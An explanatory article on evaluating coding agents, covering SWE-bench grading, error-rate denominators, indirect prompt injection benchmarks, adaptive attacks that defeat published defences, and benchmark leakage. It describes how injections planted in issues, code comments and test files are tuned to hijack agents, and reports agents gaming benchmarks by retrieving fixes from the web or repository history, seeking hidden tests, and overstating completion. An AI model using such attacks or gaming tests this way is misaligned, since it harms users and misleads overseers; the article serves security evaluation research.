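# Evaluating coding agents: adaptive attacks, benchmark leakage, drift and statistical rollout gates

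## How coding agents are tested and what the error rates mean

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a code repository, change files in it and run commands, usually over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. Coding agents fix bugs, sort incoming bug reports, review proposed changes and run commands inside the automated pipelines that build and test software. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the task and collects the result.

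Test scores help people decide how much a coding agent may do before a person reviews the result. Most of these scores come from two kinds of test. Capability tests measure whether the agent can do a piece of work, and security tests measure whether an outsider can turn it to some other purpose while it works. Both produce percentages, which are easy to misread because an evaluator can honestly report the same thirty mistakes as an error rate of 3%, 4.5% or 10%, depending on the denominator.

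### One task, from issue to verdict

SWE-bench is a capability test that many later ones imitate. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and discarded candidates that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, each with a human-written fix, the gold patch, as its reference.

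Jimenez and colleagues use the task sphinx-8713 as a worked example. Sphinx generates documentation, and the issue reports that one of its extensions formats a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood just before the human fix, but not the fix or the tests. In this early experiment, a fine-tuned model called SWE-Llama also had the relevant files selected for it and wrote its patch in one go, whereas a current agent has to find the files itself. SWE-Llama changed the right function, but its patch behaved as if the setting were always on, while the human fix checks the setting first.

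The grading program now resets the repository to its starting point, adds the tests that came with the human fix, applies the model's patch and runs all the tests. Some tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the reported problem is gone. Others passed before and after, so they show whether the patch broke something that used to work. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call the first group evaluation tests and the second regression tests. The median SWE-bench task has one evaluation test and 51 regression tests.

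A patch must pass every test, and one failure makes the whole attempt unsuccessful under the official rule described in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026). For sphinx-8713, the mistake made the patch fail a test that builds documentation with the setting off, so the task counted as unresolved. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks an old feature scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. The headline score is the share of tasks resolved. In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96%. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

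A patch marked "resolved" can still be wrong, because tests check only some of a program's behaviours. A correct patch can also fail. In one Django task that Aggarwal and Hu describe, the issue asks only that a date field stop crashing when somebody submits an absurdly large year, but the hidden test passes only if the code returns exactly the string "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but scores zero.

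### The same task with an attacker in it

A security test can start from the same sort of bug fix and plant an attacker's instructions in material the agent will read, which is known as indirect prompt injection. Language models receive instructions and data in one stream of text and have no reliable way to tell them apart. On GitHub, anyone with an account can write some of that data. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a live case from July 2026 in which an ordinary-looking bug report contained instructions, invisible on the web page, for the project's own issue-sorting agent to expose an access token.

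*CodeIPI*, a test in the public library Inspect Evals, measures how often a coding agent follows malicious instructions planted in its task material. It has 45 small bug-fixing tasks. In 35 of them, the issue text, a code comment, the README or a configuration file contains an attacker's instruction. The other ten contain no attack and are used to check whether the agent refuses legitimate work. The scorer checks for fake secrets in the agent's output, marked commands in its history and system files that changed while it worked. The attack success rate is the share of the 35 attacked tasks in which the agent followed the planted instruction.

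Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied, at least in part, in four of the 35 (an attack success rate of 11.4%) and finished every bug fix. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each complied in five, but GPT-4o completed 73.3% of the tasks and GPT-4o-mini 44.4%. An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so a security score means little without a record of the work done. These figures are also somewhat suspect because they date from 9 April 2026, five days before the maintainers corrected the scorer, which had not been checking one of the places where a leaked secret can appear.

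The attack success rate also depends on its denominator. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 30 tasks and succeeds once on each of six tasks, the rate is 2% of attempts but 20% of tasks. Both figures measure how often attacks succeed once they arrive, not how often they arrive. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million. When they replayed those attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

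An attack's success rate also depends on the harness, the task and its wording, not just the model. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports attacks on agents through poisoned repository files. With one combination of task and wording, the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 40.0% of the time in the Codex harness and 14.7% of the time in OpenCode. The Codex rate was 5.0% on an ordinarily worded bug fix. Small samples also make rates harder to compare. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), standard injections succeeded against Codex in 23.3% of cases and against Claude Code in 16.7%, but with 30 cases, that is a difference of only two, too few to clearly rank the agents. Claude Code also completed noticeably less of its legitimate work.

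### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to choose a model, then run it inside their own harness, on their own code, with their own permissions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes this as evaluating agents as models and deploying them as systems, and warns that either an easier test or a better system can raise a score.

SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard way for laboratories to report progress when announcing new models. OpenAI says that tracking and forecasting this kind of coding ability is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for monitoring dangerous capabilities.

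Deciding what an agent may merge unattended is the most demanding use of these test results. Teams making that decision need to know how many of the accepted patches are wrong, which a resolve rate doesn't measure. That number depends on the verifier, which is whatever tests, program, model or person decides whether to accept a patch. An agent's own report that it has finished is not enough. In one set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak presents, a model submitted its work as finished in 100% of its trials, but an outside check found 44% of the tasks resolved.

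Existing merge habits may also be a poor guide. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at performance fixes by coding agents and detected no association between whether a fix included a test and whether maintainers merged it. Most of the merged tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fixes worked.

### Four rates from one table

Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches, of which 700 are correct. The verifier accepts 660 and sends the remainder to a human.

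| | Correct | Wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 630 | 30 | 660 |
| Sent to a human | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Submitted | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct, 630 out of 660, or 95.5%. The accepted-error rate is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, 30 out of 660, or 4.5%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong patches that the verifier accepted, 30 out of 300, or 10%. Coverage is the share of all submitted work that goes through without a human, 660 out of 1,000, or 66%.

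"False acceptance" could refer to any of three rates here. The verifier accepted 30 wrong patches, which is 10% of the wrong patches, 4.5% of the accepted patches and 3% of all submissions. An engineer improving the verifier needs the 10% figure, while anyone who relies on the merged code needs the 4.5% figure.

Mixing up denominators also produces meaningless comparisons in the research literature. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, examined 33 studies of how well tests separate good patches from bad, and declined to pool the results for this reason. One study's test generators exposed 51 of 189 patches as wrong (27%), and another's exposed 274 of 381 (72%). These rates aren't comparable because the 189 included correct patches, while all 381 had already been labelled wrong.

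The accepted-error rate also moves when the verifier does not. Let *w* be the share of submitted patches that are wrong, *a* the share of correct patches the verifier accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate. Then

precision = (1 − *w*)*a* / ((1 − *w*)*a* + *wf*).

In the table, *w* is 0.3, *a* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1. If *w* rises to 0.5, perhaps because the agent has moved on to harder work, precision falls to 90% and the accepted-error rate more than doubles, from 4.5% to 10%, even though the verifier is as good as before.

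Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, show the effect with a real reviewer. They gave Claude models 90 agent-written Django patches that had all passed the benchmark's tests. By stricter tests and a recheck of the labels, 55 of them were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, at high effort, accepted 25 of those 55, a false acceptance rate of 45%. The share of accepted patches that are correct also depends on how many incoming patches are wrong. If 16.7% are wrong, which is the paper's count for Django, 91.2% of the patches this reviewer accepts are correct, compared with 83.3% with no reviewer. If half are wrong, 67.5% of the patches it accepts are correct.

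Two of the three authors work for a company whose product gates code in this way, though the results are not very favorable to the approach. A bigger concern is that some labels may be wrong. According to another copy of Claude Opus 5.5, for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the issue may never have asked for what the failing test checks, so some of the reviewer's apparent mistakes may have been correct decisions.

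Any one of the four rates can look excellent while others are poor. A verifier that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. One that accepts everything has full coverage but, in the example, an accepted-error rate of 30%. One that accepts only fifty spelling corrections can reach 100% precision at 5% coverage. If an agent is right 95.5% of the time, a verifier that accepts all its patches unread matches the precision in the table, even though it accepts every wrong patch.

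Real filters make milder versions of this trade-off. Wu and colleagues cite one that used generated tests to select patches and reached 47.8% precision, but kept only 20% of the patches that would have passed the benchmark. Reporting precision, false acceptance and coverage together makes results much harder to misrepresent, because a reader can reconstruct the whole table from them. Multiplying the 66% coverage by the 4.5% error rate among accepted submissions gives the 3% of all submissions that are wrong and accepted. Dividing that by the 10% false acceptance rate gives the 30% of all submissions that were wrong.

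All of this assumes that we know which 700 patches are correct. In a study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers per patch, and all five agreed on only 118. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels when they rechecked them. A difference of one or two percentage points between verifiers can easily be smaller than the uncertainty in the labels. Sample size adds further uncertainty, which calls for confidence bounds.

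### How a score stops describing real use

Even a correctly labelled rate measures performance only under test conditions, which may not hold in real use, partly because attackers adapt. CodeIPI plants a fixed set of instructions written without knowledge of the defence being tested, while real attackers can study their target and revise their instructions. Of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, one in five named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests that the attacker had read the project's configuration first.

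SWE-bench answers leak into training data because the tasks come from public code that model developers also train on. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 after its audit found that the models it tested could reproduce parts of the tasks or their solutions from memory. Grading errors are a separate problem and occur in the two directions already described. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to look for tests that demand more than the task states, and the models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified. Fixing one problem leaves the other in place because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a new task can have weak tests and a well-tested task can have a leaked solution.

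A change in the model, harness, code base or mix of work can make an earlier measurement unrepresentative. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, resistance to instructions planted in code comments rose from four cases in ten to nine in ten on CodeIPI, while resistance to those in configuration files fell from five in five to four in five. In the example above, a change in the mix of work raised the share of wrong patches from 30% to 50%. The false acceptance rate stayed at 10%, so a team that monitored only that rate would not have noticed that the share of errors in its merged code had more than doubled.

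## Why fixed attack sets overstate security

A static attack set is a list of attacks that evaluators choose before they test a defence. Static sets are easy to run and repeat, and evaluators have used them to test most published defences against prompt injection, but real attackers aren't limited to the list.

Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces requests for human approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of it. An outside firm working for Anthropic ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time. The exact rate is uncertain because his sample was small, but no one could have predicted it from the firm's 720 failed attempts.

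### An average and a maximum

Static and adaptive tests both report an "attack success rate", but they measure different things. Suppose that attack *a* succeeds on task *t* with probability *p*(*t*, *a*). Then

static rate = the average of *p*(*t*, *a*) over all tasks and all listed attacks

adaptive rate = the average, over all tasks, of the highest *p*(*t*, *a*) found within the budget.

The budget is whatever limits the search, such as the number of attempts, computing time or hours of expert work. Weak attacks in a fixed set lower the measured attack success rate without making the agent any safer, because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

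Inspect Evals' published results for CodeIPI, its test with 35 planted instructions, show how much the mix of attacks matters. Claude Sonnet 4 complied at least partly in six of ten cases when the instruction was in a code comment, in five of ten when it was in the issue text, and in none when it was in a README (ten cases) or a configuration file (five cases). Overall, it complied in 11 of 35 cases, or 31%. An attacker who noticed the pattern would use only code comments and could expect a rate closer to 60%. An evaluator who added more README attacks would lower the overall rate without making the model safer.

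The form of an attack also affects how often it succeeds. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested agents that write and run code. Attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time when written as descriptions of code, 55.6% as plain-language instructions and 48.4% as code.

The success rate measured with adaptive attacks is only a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve, because a bigger budget or a better search might find a more effective attack. Evaluators need to rerun the winning attack, since the best of many candidates may have succeeded once by luck. Tests also miss some kinds of attack entirely. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, covered 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, such as planting something in an agent's memory that takes effect weeks later.

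### Repeated attempts

On a public repository, an attacker whose first bug report fails can simply file another. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An attack with a 1% success rate per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. That rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate in Anthropic's testing against an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

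Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, now include attack success rates by number of attempts. The table below compares some of these rates with what the formula predicts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the rows do not form a single trend.

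| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates all fall short of the prediction, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts break the easy tasks early and then keep failing on the hard ones. The formula therefore gives the maximum rate for an attacker who doesn't learn from failure, reached only if every task is equally vulnerable. An attacker can exceed that rate by learning from failed attempts and improving later ones.

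Opus 5's 2.0% was the best result in its comparison. The most robust model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% after 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%. But Anthropic helped to build the benchmark, together with the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes. TechFeed describes it as a collection of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, so the test measures how well a model withstands repeated ready-made attacks, rather than how Opus 5 would fare against someone designing attacks specifically for it.

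Results also depend on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that in a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed, even without extra safeguards. This is encouraging for coding agents, but Auto Mode's 0.00% also looked encouraging, so the result may overstate their security.

### How an adaptive attack works

An adaptive attacker writes an injection, plants it where the agent will read it, scores what the agent does, then revises the injection and tries again until the attack works well enough or the budget runs out. The attacker may be a person, a search program or a language model. It doesn't need to know which defence it faces, since the defence affects every result it learns from.

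Elad Meged of Novee Security followed a version of this cycle by hand against Anthropic's workflow for running Claude Code on GitHub. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he describes reporting a flaw, waiting for the fix and then using the fix to decide where to look next. Each fix closed the hole he had reported, but by the final round he could still recover secrets through a channel that none of the fixes had closed.

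Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same idea to 12 published defences. Some target prompt injection, while others target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work from four kinds: gradient methods that use a model's internal calculations, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising candidates, and an online competition with over 500 human participants. They gave the attackers large computing budgets and, in some cases, the defence's own confidence scores.

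Two of the defences change the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks such as banking and travel booking, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. The evolutionary search raised the rates above 95% for both. Against a model trained to resist known injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that look for malicious text, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

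A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the calls probably came from the data rather than the user. The search still reached a 76% attack success rate by finding injections that took effect only in the real run. The rate rose to 95% once the attacker knew how MELON worked.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether these defences could be broken at all, so their numbers do not estimate what an ordinary attacker would achieve. They also warn against ranking the defences by these results, because the benchmarks differed. The finding that simple fixed tests had missed serious weaknesses is much better supported. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already bypassed eight defences,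 with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

Even these attacks were not the strongest possible. On a selected subset of cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but an evaluator who had relied on the program would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses. A failed attack shows only that a particular attacker, with a particular budget, did not break the defence, not that the defence is secure.

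### Attackers with small budgets

Most attackers can't see a filter's confidence scores or recruit 500 people. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) uses *AutoDojo*, an extension of AgentDojo, to test a much weaker attacker, whose only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. A language model reviews the best attempts so far, proposes reasons the others failed and writes a new one. It has six rounds for each target.

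The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
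| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent (limits actions) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT (limits actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |

The static attacks never succeeded against PIGuard, but after six rounds of rewriting, attacks succeeded in 28% of cases. The existing attacks that AutoDojo started from succeeded at most 11.3% of the time, so most of the gain came from adapting them. Nasr and colleagues' better-informed attacker reached 71% against the same filter, though on a different underlying model. An evaluator could therefore report an attack success rate of 0%, 28% or 71% for PIGuard, depending mainly on how hard the attacker tried.

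The first row shows how loose a lower bound can be. With no defence in place, six rounds of the adaptive attack did worse than the standard, publicly available attacks that come with AgentDojo. For each task, a careful evaluator would report the result of whichever attack did better.

A low attack success rate on a fixed set may also have little to do with the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent.

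Filters such as PIGuard look for text that reads like an instruction. They work poorly when the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document says, because an attacker can then present the malicious request as ordinary data. On such tasks, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard 64% of the time. A coding agent asked to "fix the issue described here" may be similarly vulnerable, since much of what it does depends on text that a stranger can write.

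*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) tests attackers that can react during the attack. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another over 15 rounds. The attacker sees the earlier responses, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the last. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0% of the time over all 15.

Some of that increase comes from trying more often, since fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. The comparison shows that a first-turn score can badly understate the risk, but it does not show how much the attacker gained by adapting. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacking model may miss more than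 half of what a small group would find.

Longer interactions cause similar problems when the attacker is the user. Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code* (2026) reports a test of GitHub Copilot by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute. The models supplied harmful content in eight of 816 cases when the researchers asked for it in a single prompt, and in all 816 when they spread the request across an ordinary-looking programming job. This is a jailbreak rather than prompt injection, but a test that scores one prompt at a time would also miss it.

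### Where the 85% figure comes from

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies and states in its abstract that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences. That figure is not an average across the 78 studies.

The "85%+" in the body of the review is the share of attack types that compromised at least one of the three platforms tested in *MCPSecBench* (2025). This benchmark covers 17 types of attack on systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. The success rates behind the figure range from 33.3% for one group of attacks on Claude Desktop to 100% on every platform for attacks on the protocol itself.

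The review also contains a table of adaptive attack success rates against six defences, which average about 86%, but the table is unreliable. Maloyan and Namiot attribute it to Nasr and colleagues, whose paper reports 71% for PIGuard where the table has 89%, and more than 90% for Google's Model Armor where the table has 78%. Two of the six defences are not among the 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested. The 85% figure is therefore not a usable estimate of how often an attack on a coding assistant will succeed.

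### The same attack on different coding tasks

Most of the adaptive studies use office tasks, so evidence from real repositories is valuable even when the attacks are static. *Beyond the Payload*, the study of poisoned repositories, kept the attacker's goal the same and varied the user's request. It covers 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 repositories, about 480 for each of four tasks.

| Task | Attack success rate |
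|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

*Beyond the Payload* describes this as a difference of up to 4.5-fold, although 45.5% divided by 8.6% is 5.3. The difference is too big to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are 41.1 to 50.0% for running tests and 6.4 to 11.5% for fixing bugs.

The attacker had poisoned a test file in both of those tasks. An agent told to run the tests usually just runs them, while an agent fixing a bug is more selective about which files it reads and runs. Among runs in which the agent had read the poisoned file, it raised an alert 35.7% of the time when installing the project but only 11.3% of the time when running tests.

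Written security rules made Codex more likely to raise an alert but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the alert came after the malicious code had run. Very terse requests did reduce successful attacks, apparently because the agent did less work and so ran fewer of the poisoned files.

Every legitimate task in CodeIPI is a bug fix, the kind of task with the lowest attack success rate here, so a good CodeIPI score may be weak evidence of security for an agent whose main job is to run tests. *Beyond the Payload* is also limited, because all its attacks try to steal a secret and its agents could act without human approval.

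### Defences that have held so far

Progent and DRIFT did much better than the filters against AutoDojo. Both use the user's request to work out which tool calls the agent should need and block calls that don't fit, so they don't have to recognise an attack. If the user has asked for a summary, the agent can't send a payment, however persuasive the injected text is.

Across the five models tested, adaptive attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time against Progent and 9.0% against DRIFT. They more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on some models, but on the models that were easy to attack, the rate remained far below the rate without a defence.

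AutoDojo's tests were too narrow to show that this kind of defence is safe. They covered three sets of tasks, in banking, travel and workplace messaging, and no coding. The attacker had six rounds and saw only whether an attack succeeded or failed. To save money, the researchers developed the attacks against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper supporting model, then measured success against the full versions. This may have made the defences look stronger than they are. Nasr and colleagues did not test any defence of this type, so their results do not show that all defences fail.

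It is also unclear how well the approach transfers to coding. An agent that has to run tests needs permission to execute code from the repository, so a policy that allows the test command also allows any code an attacker has put in the test files. The policy would therefore have to limit network connections and access to secrets as well as the agent's choice of tools.

Training can also help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a system that trains an agent on varied attacks and teaches it to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the trained agent less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times succeeded in up to four of 40 deliberately difficult cases (10%). That is a respectable result against persistent attackers,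 but the sample and the models were small.

### Counting the legitimate work a defence blocks

A defence can improve its security score by interfering with legitimate work, as PIGuard did in AutoDojo. With no attack under way, PIGuard cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 43.9%. The damage was worst in travel booking, where the filter removed harmless sentences that the agent needed from hotel reviews and descriptions. Completion rates there fell to between 5% and 25%, depending on the model.

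Limiting the agent's actions can also keep it from finishing its tasks. DRIFT reduced task completion by 18 to 30 percentage points on four of the five models because it blocked legitimate steps that it had not predicted. Progent reduced it by up to 11 points. On GPT-4o-mini, attack success was similar with Progent (7.7%) and DRIFT (6.4%), but the agent finished 63.2% of its tasks with Progent and only 49.1% with DRIFT, a difference that a team might miss if it looked only at attack success.

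Evaluators should also measure how many tasks an agent completes while under attack. Some filters discard the whole document when they find something suspicious, including the information the user wanted, so an attacker can disrupt the work even when the filter blocks the attack. In one PIPETTE experiment, the PromptGuard filter blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

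CodeIPI has ten harmless test cases, and none of the models refused any of them. But a defence that wrongly blocked one legitimate task in twenty would still pass all ten about 60% of the time.

### What static sets are still good for

Because their attacks stay the same, static sets are useful for regression checks, which show whether a change has brought back an old weakness. A team can rerun the set after every change to the model, prompt or harness and investigate any attacks that start to work.

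Fixed attack sets also provide a quick first test. If a defence fails against well-known attacks, as Spotlighting did on GPT-4o-mini, evaluators can show that it is inadequate without a laborious adaptive evaluation. Blocking familiar attacks has some practical value too, because many real attackers are not very sophisticated. Most of the live GitHub attacks that Nakibly and Babo found did not name the target agent's tools.

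Comparing models is another reasonable use if the harness and attacks are the same for each, but an overall ranking can hide large differences in individual scenarios. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attackers beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. Each of those scenario rates appears to rest on just 15 runs, but their 95% confidence intervals (36 to 80% and 1 to 30%) do not overlap. A team whose agent does similar work should give that result much more weight than the totals.

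Adding attacks to a fixed set helps only if they differ from the ones already there. PIPETTE trained one model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another on 4,282 from a second tool. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, which succeeded in up to 19 of 40 cases, compared with 11 for the other model. PIPETTE suggests that the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks, and reports the same pattern in three of the four set-ups tested. Counting distinct techniques would describe a fixed set better than counting attacks.

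Fixed attack sets also become less informative over time. According to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had come close to the best possible score on it. AgentDojo's standard attacks have been public since its release, and newer models were probably trained on similar text, so familiarity with the test may explain some of their apparent resistance.

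## How benchmark answers leak to the model

Every SWE-bench answer was public before the evaluation began. Leakage occurs when those answers, or details of the hidden tests, reach the model. This can happen long before the evaluation, when a developer trains the model on the public repository, or during it, when the agent looks up the fix.

Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which its training data contains nothing new. Using only tasks newer than the cutoff removes contamination, which is leakage through training data. It does not prevent leakage through the task description, the repository's history or the web.

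### Answers in the training data

A copy of a repository made after a bug fix contains the fix and usually its tests, so a model trained on that copy may learn both. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites an estimate that 94% of SWE-bench issues predate the training cutoffs of the most common models, which shows only that the models could have seen them. It also cites a search of training data for StarCoder, an open model, that found duplicates of 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Most commercial laboratories keep their training data private, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour.

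A model can also learn the answer from release notes and discussions that describe the fix, without seeing the fix itself. OpenAI gives an example from Django, where the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was introduced around Django 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Removing the benchmark's repositories from the training data would not reliably prevent this, since release notes and tutorials appear on many other sites.

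A cutoff removes both of these channels if it comes before the fix and everything written about it. Contributors may propose a solution long before a maintainer merges it, so a task dated by its merge can look new even though the model was trained on the discussion that led to it. The date the issue was opened is a safer guide.

### Answers in the task description or the repository

Some issues contain their own solution. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public tasks and adds human-written requirements to each issue. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of them in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and found 22 whose main defect was that the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests. One set of instructions named the function to change and the block of code within it. The repaired version describes only the error the user's program should receive.

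It is often hard to tell whether an instruction gives too much away. An instruction has to state everything the tests check, or correct solutions will fail, but a very complete one starts to resemble the patch. The engineers rejected 26 other warnings that an instruction gave too much away, more than for any other defect.

The fix can also be in the repository's history. Agents usually work in a copy of the repository that includes its history. If the benchmark's builders copied all of that history, it may contain changes made after the task's starting point, including the fix. Users reported this problem in SWE-bench in 2025 and later in SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from these histories.

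A cutoff doesn't help with either leak, because neither depends on what the model learned in training. Evaluators have to edit the instructions and delete the later history. Some also forbid the commands that display it. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), agents were not allowed to use web retrieval or inspect the history. Where the software couldn't enforce the ban on history commands, the evaluators searched the record of each run and marked a success as a failure if the agent had used such a command.

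### Answers found online during the test

An agent with internet access can look for the merged fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own coding model, describes an audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. A model did the auditing and was not told which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the answer.

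Jain then deleted the history and blocked internet access except to approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Part of each drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons and prefers its own private benchmark. But the result is easier to believe because Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro in the study.

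A cutoff gives no protection here either, because a task created last week is just as exposed as an old one if its fix is already public. Agents may also find the benchmark itself. One agent in Jain's study found a copy of SWE-bench that displayed the hidden tests and gold patches. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After processing about 30 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), agents began to recognise that they were being tested and searched for the test's specification.

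### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems to choose the tasks for SWE-bench Verified. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined why the best models were still failing about a fifth of the 500 problems that passed this review.

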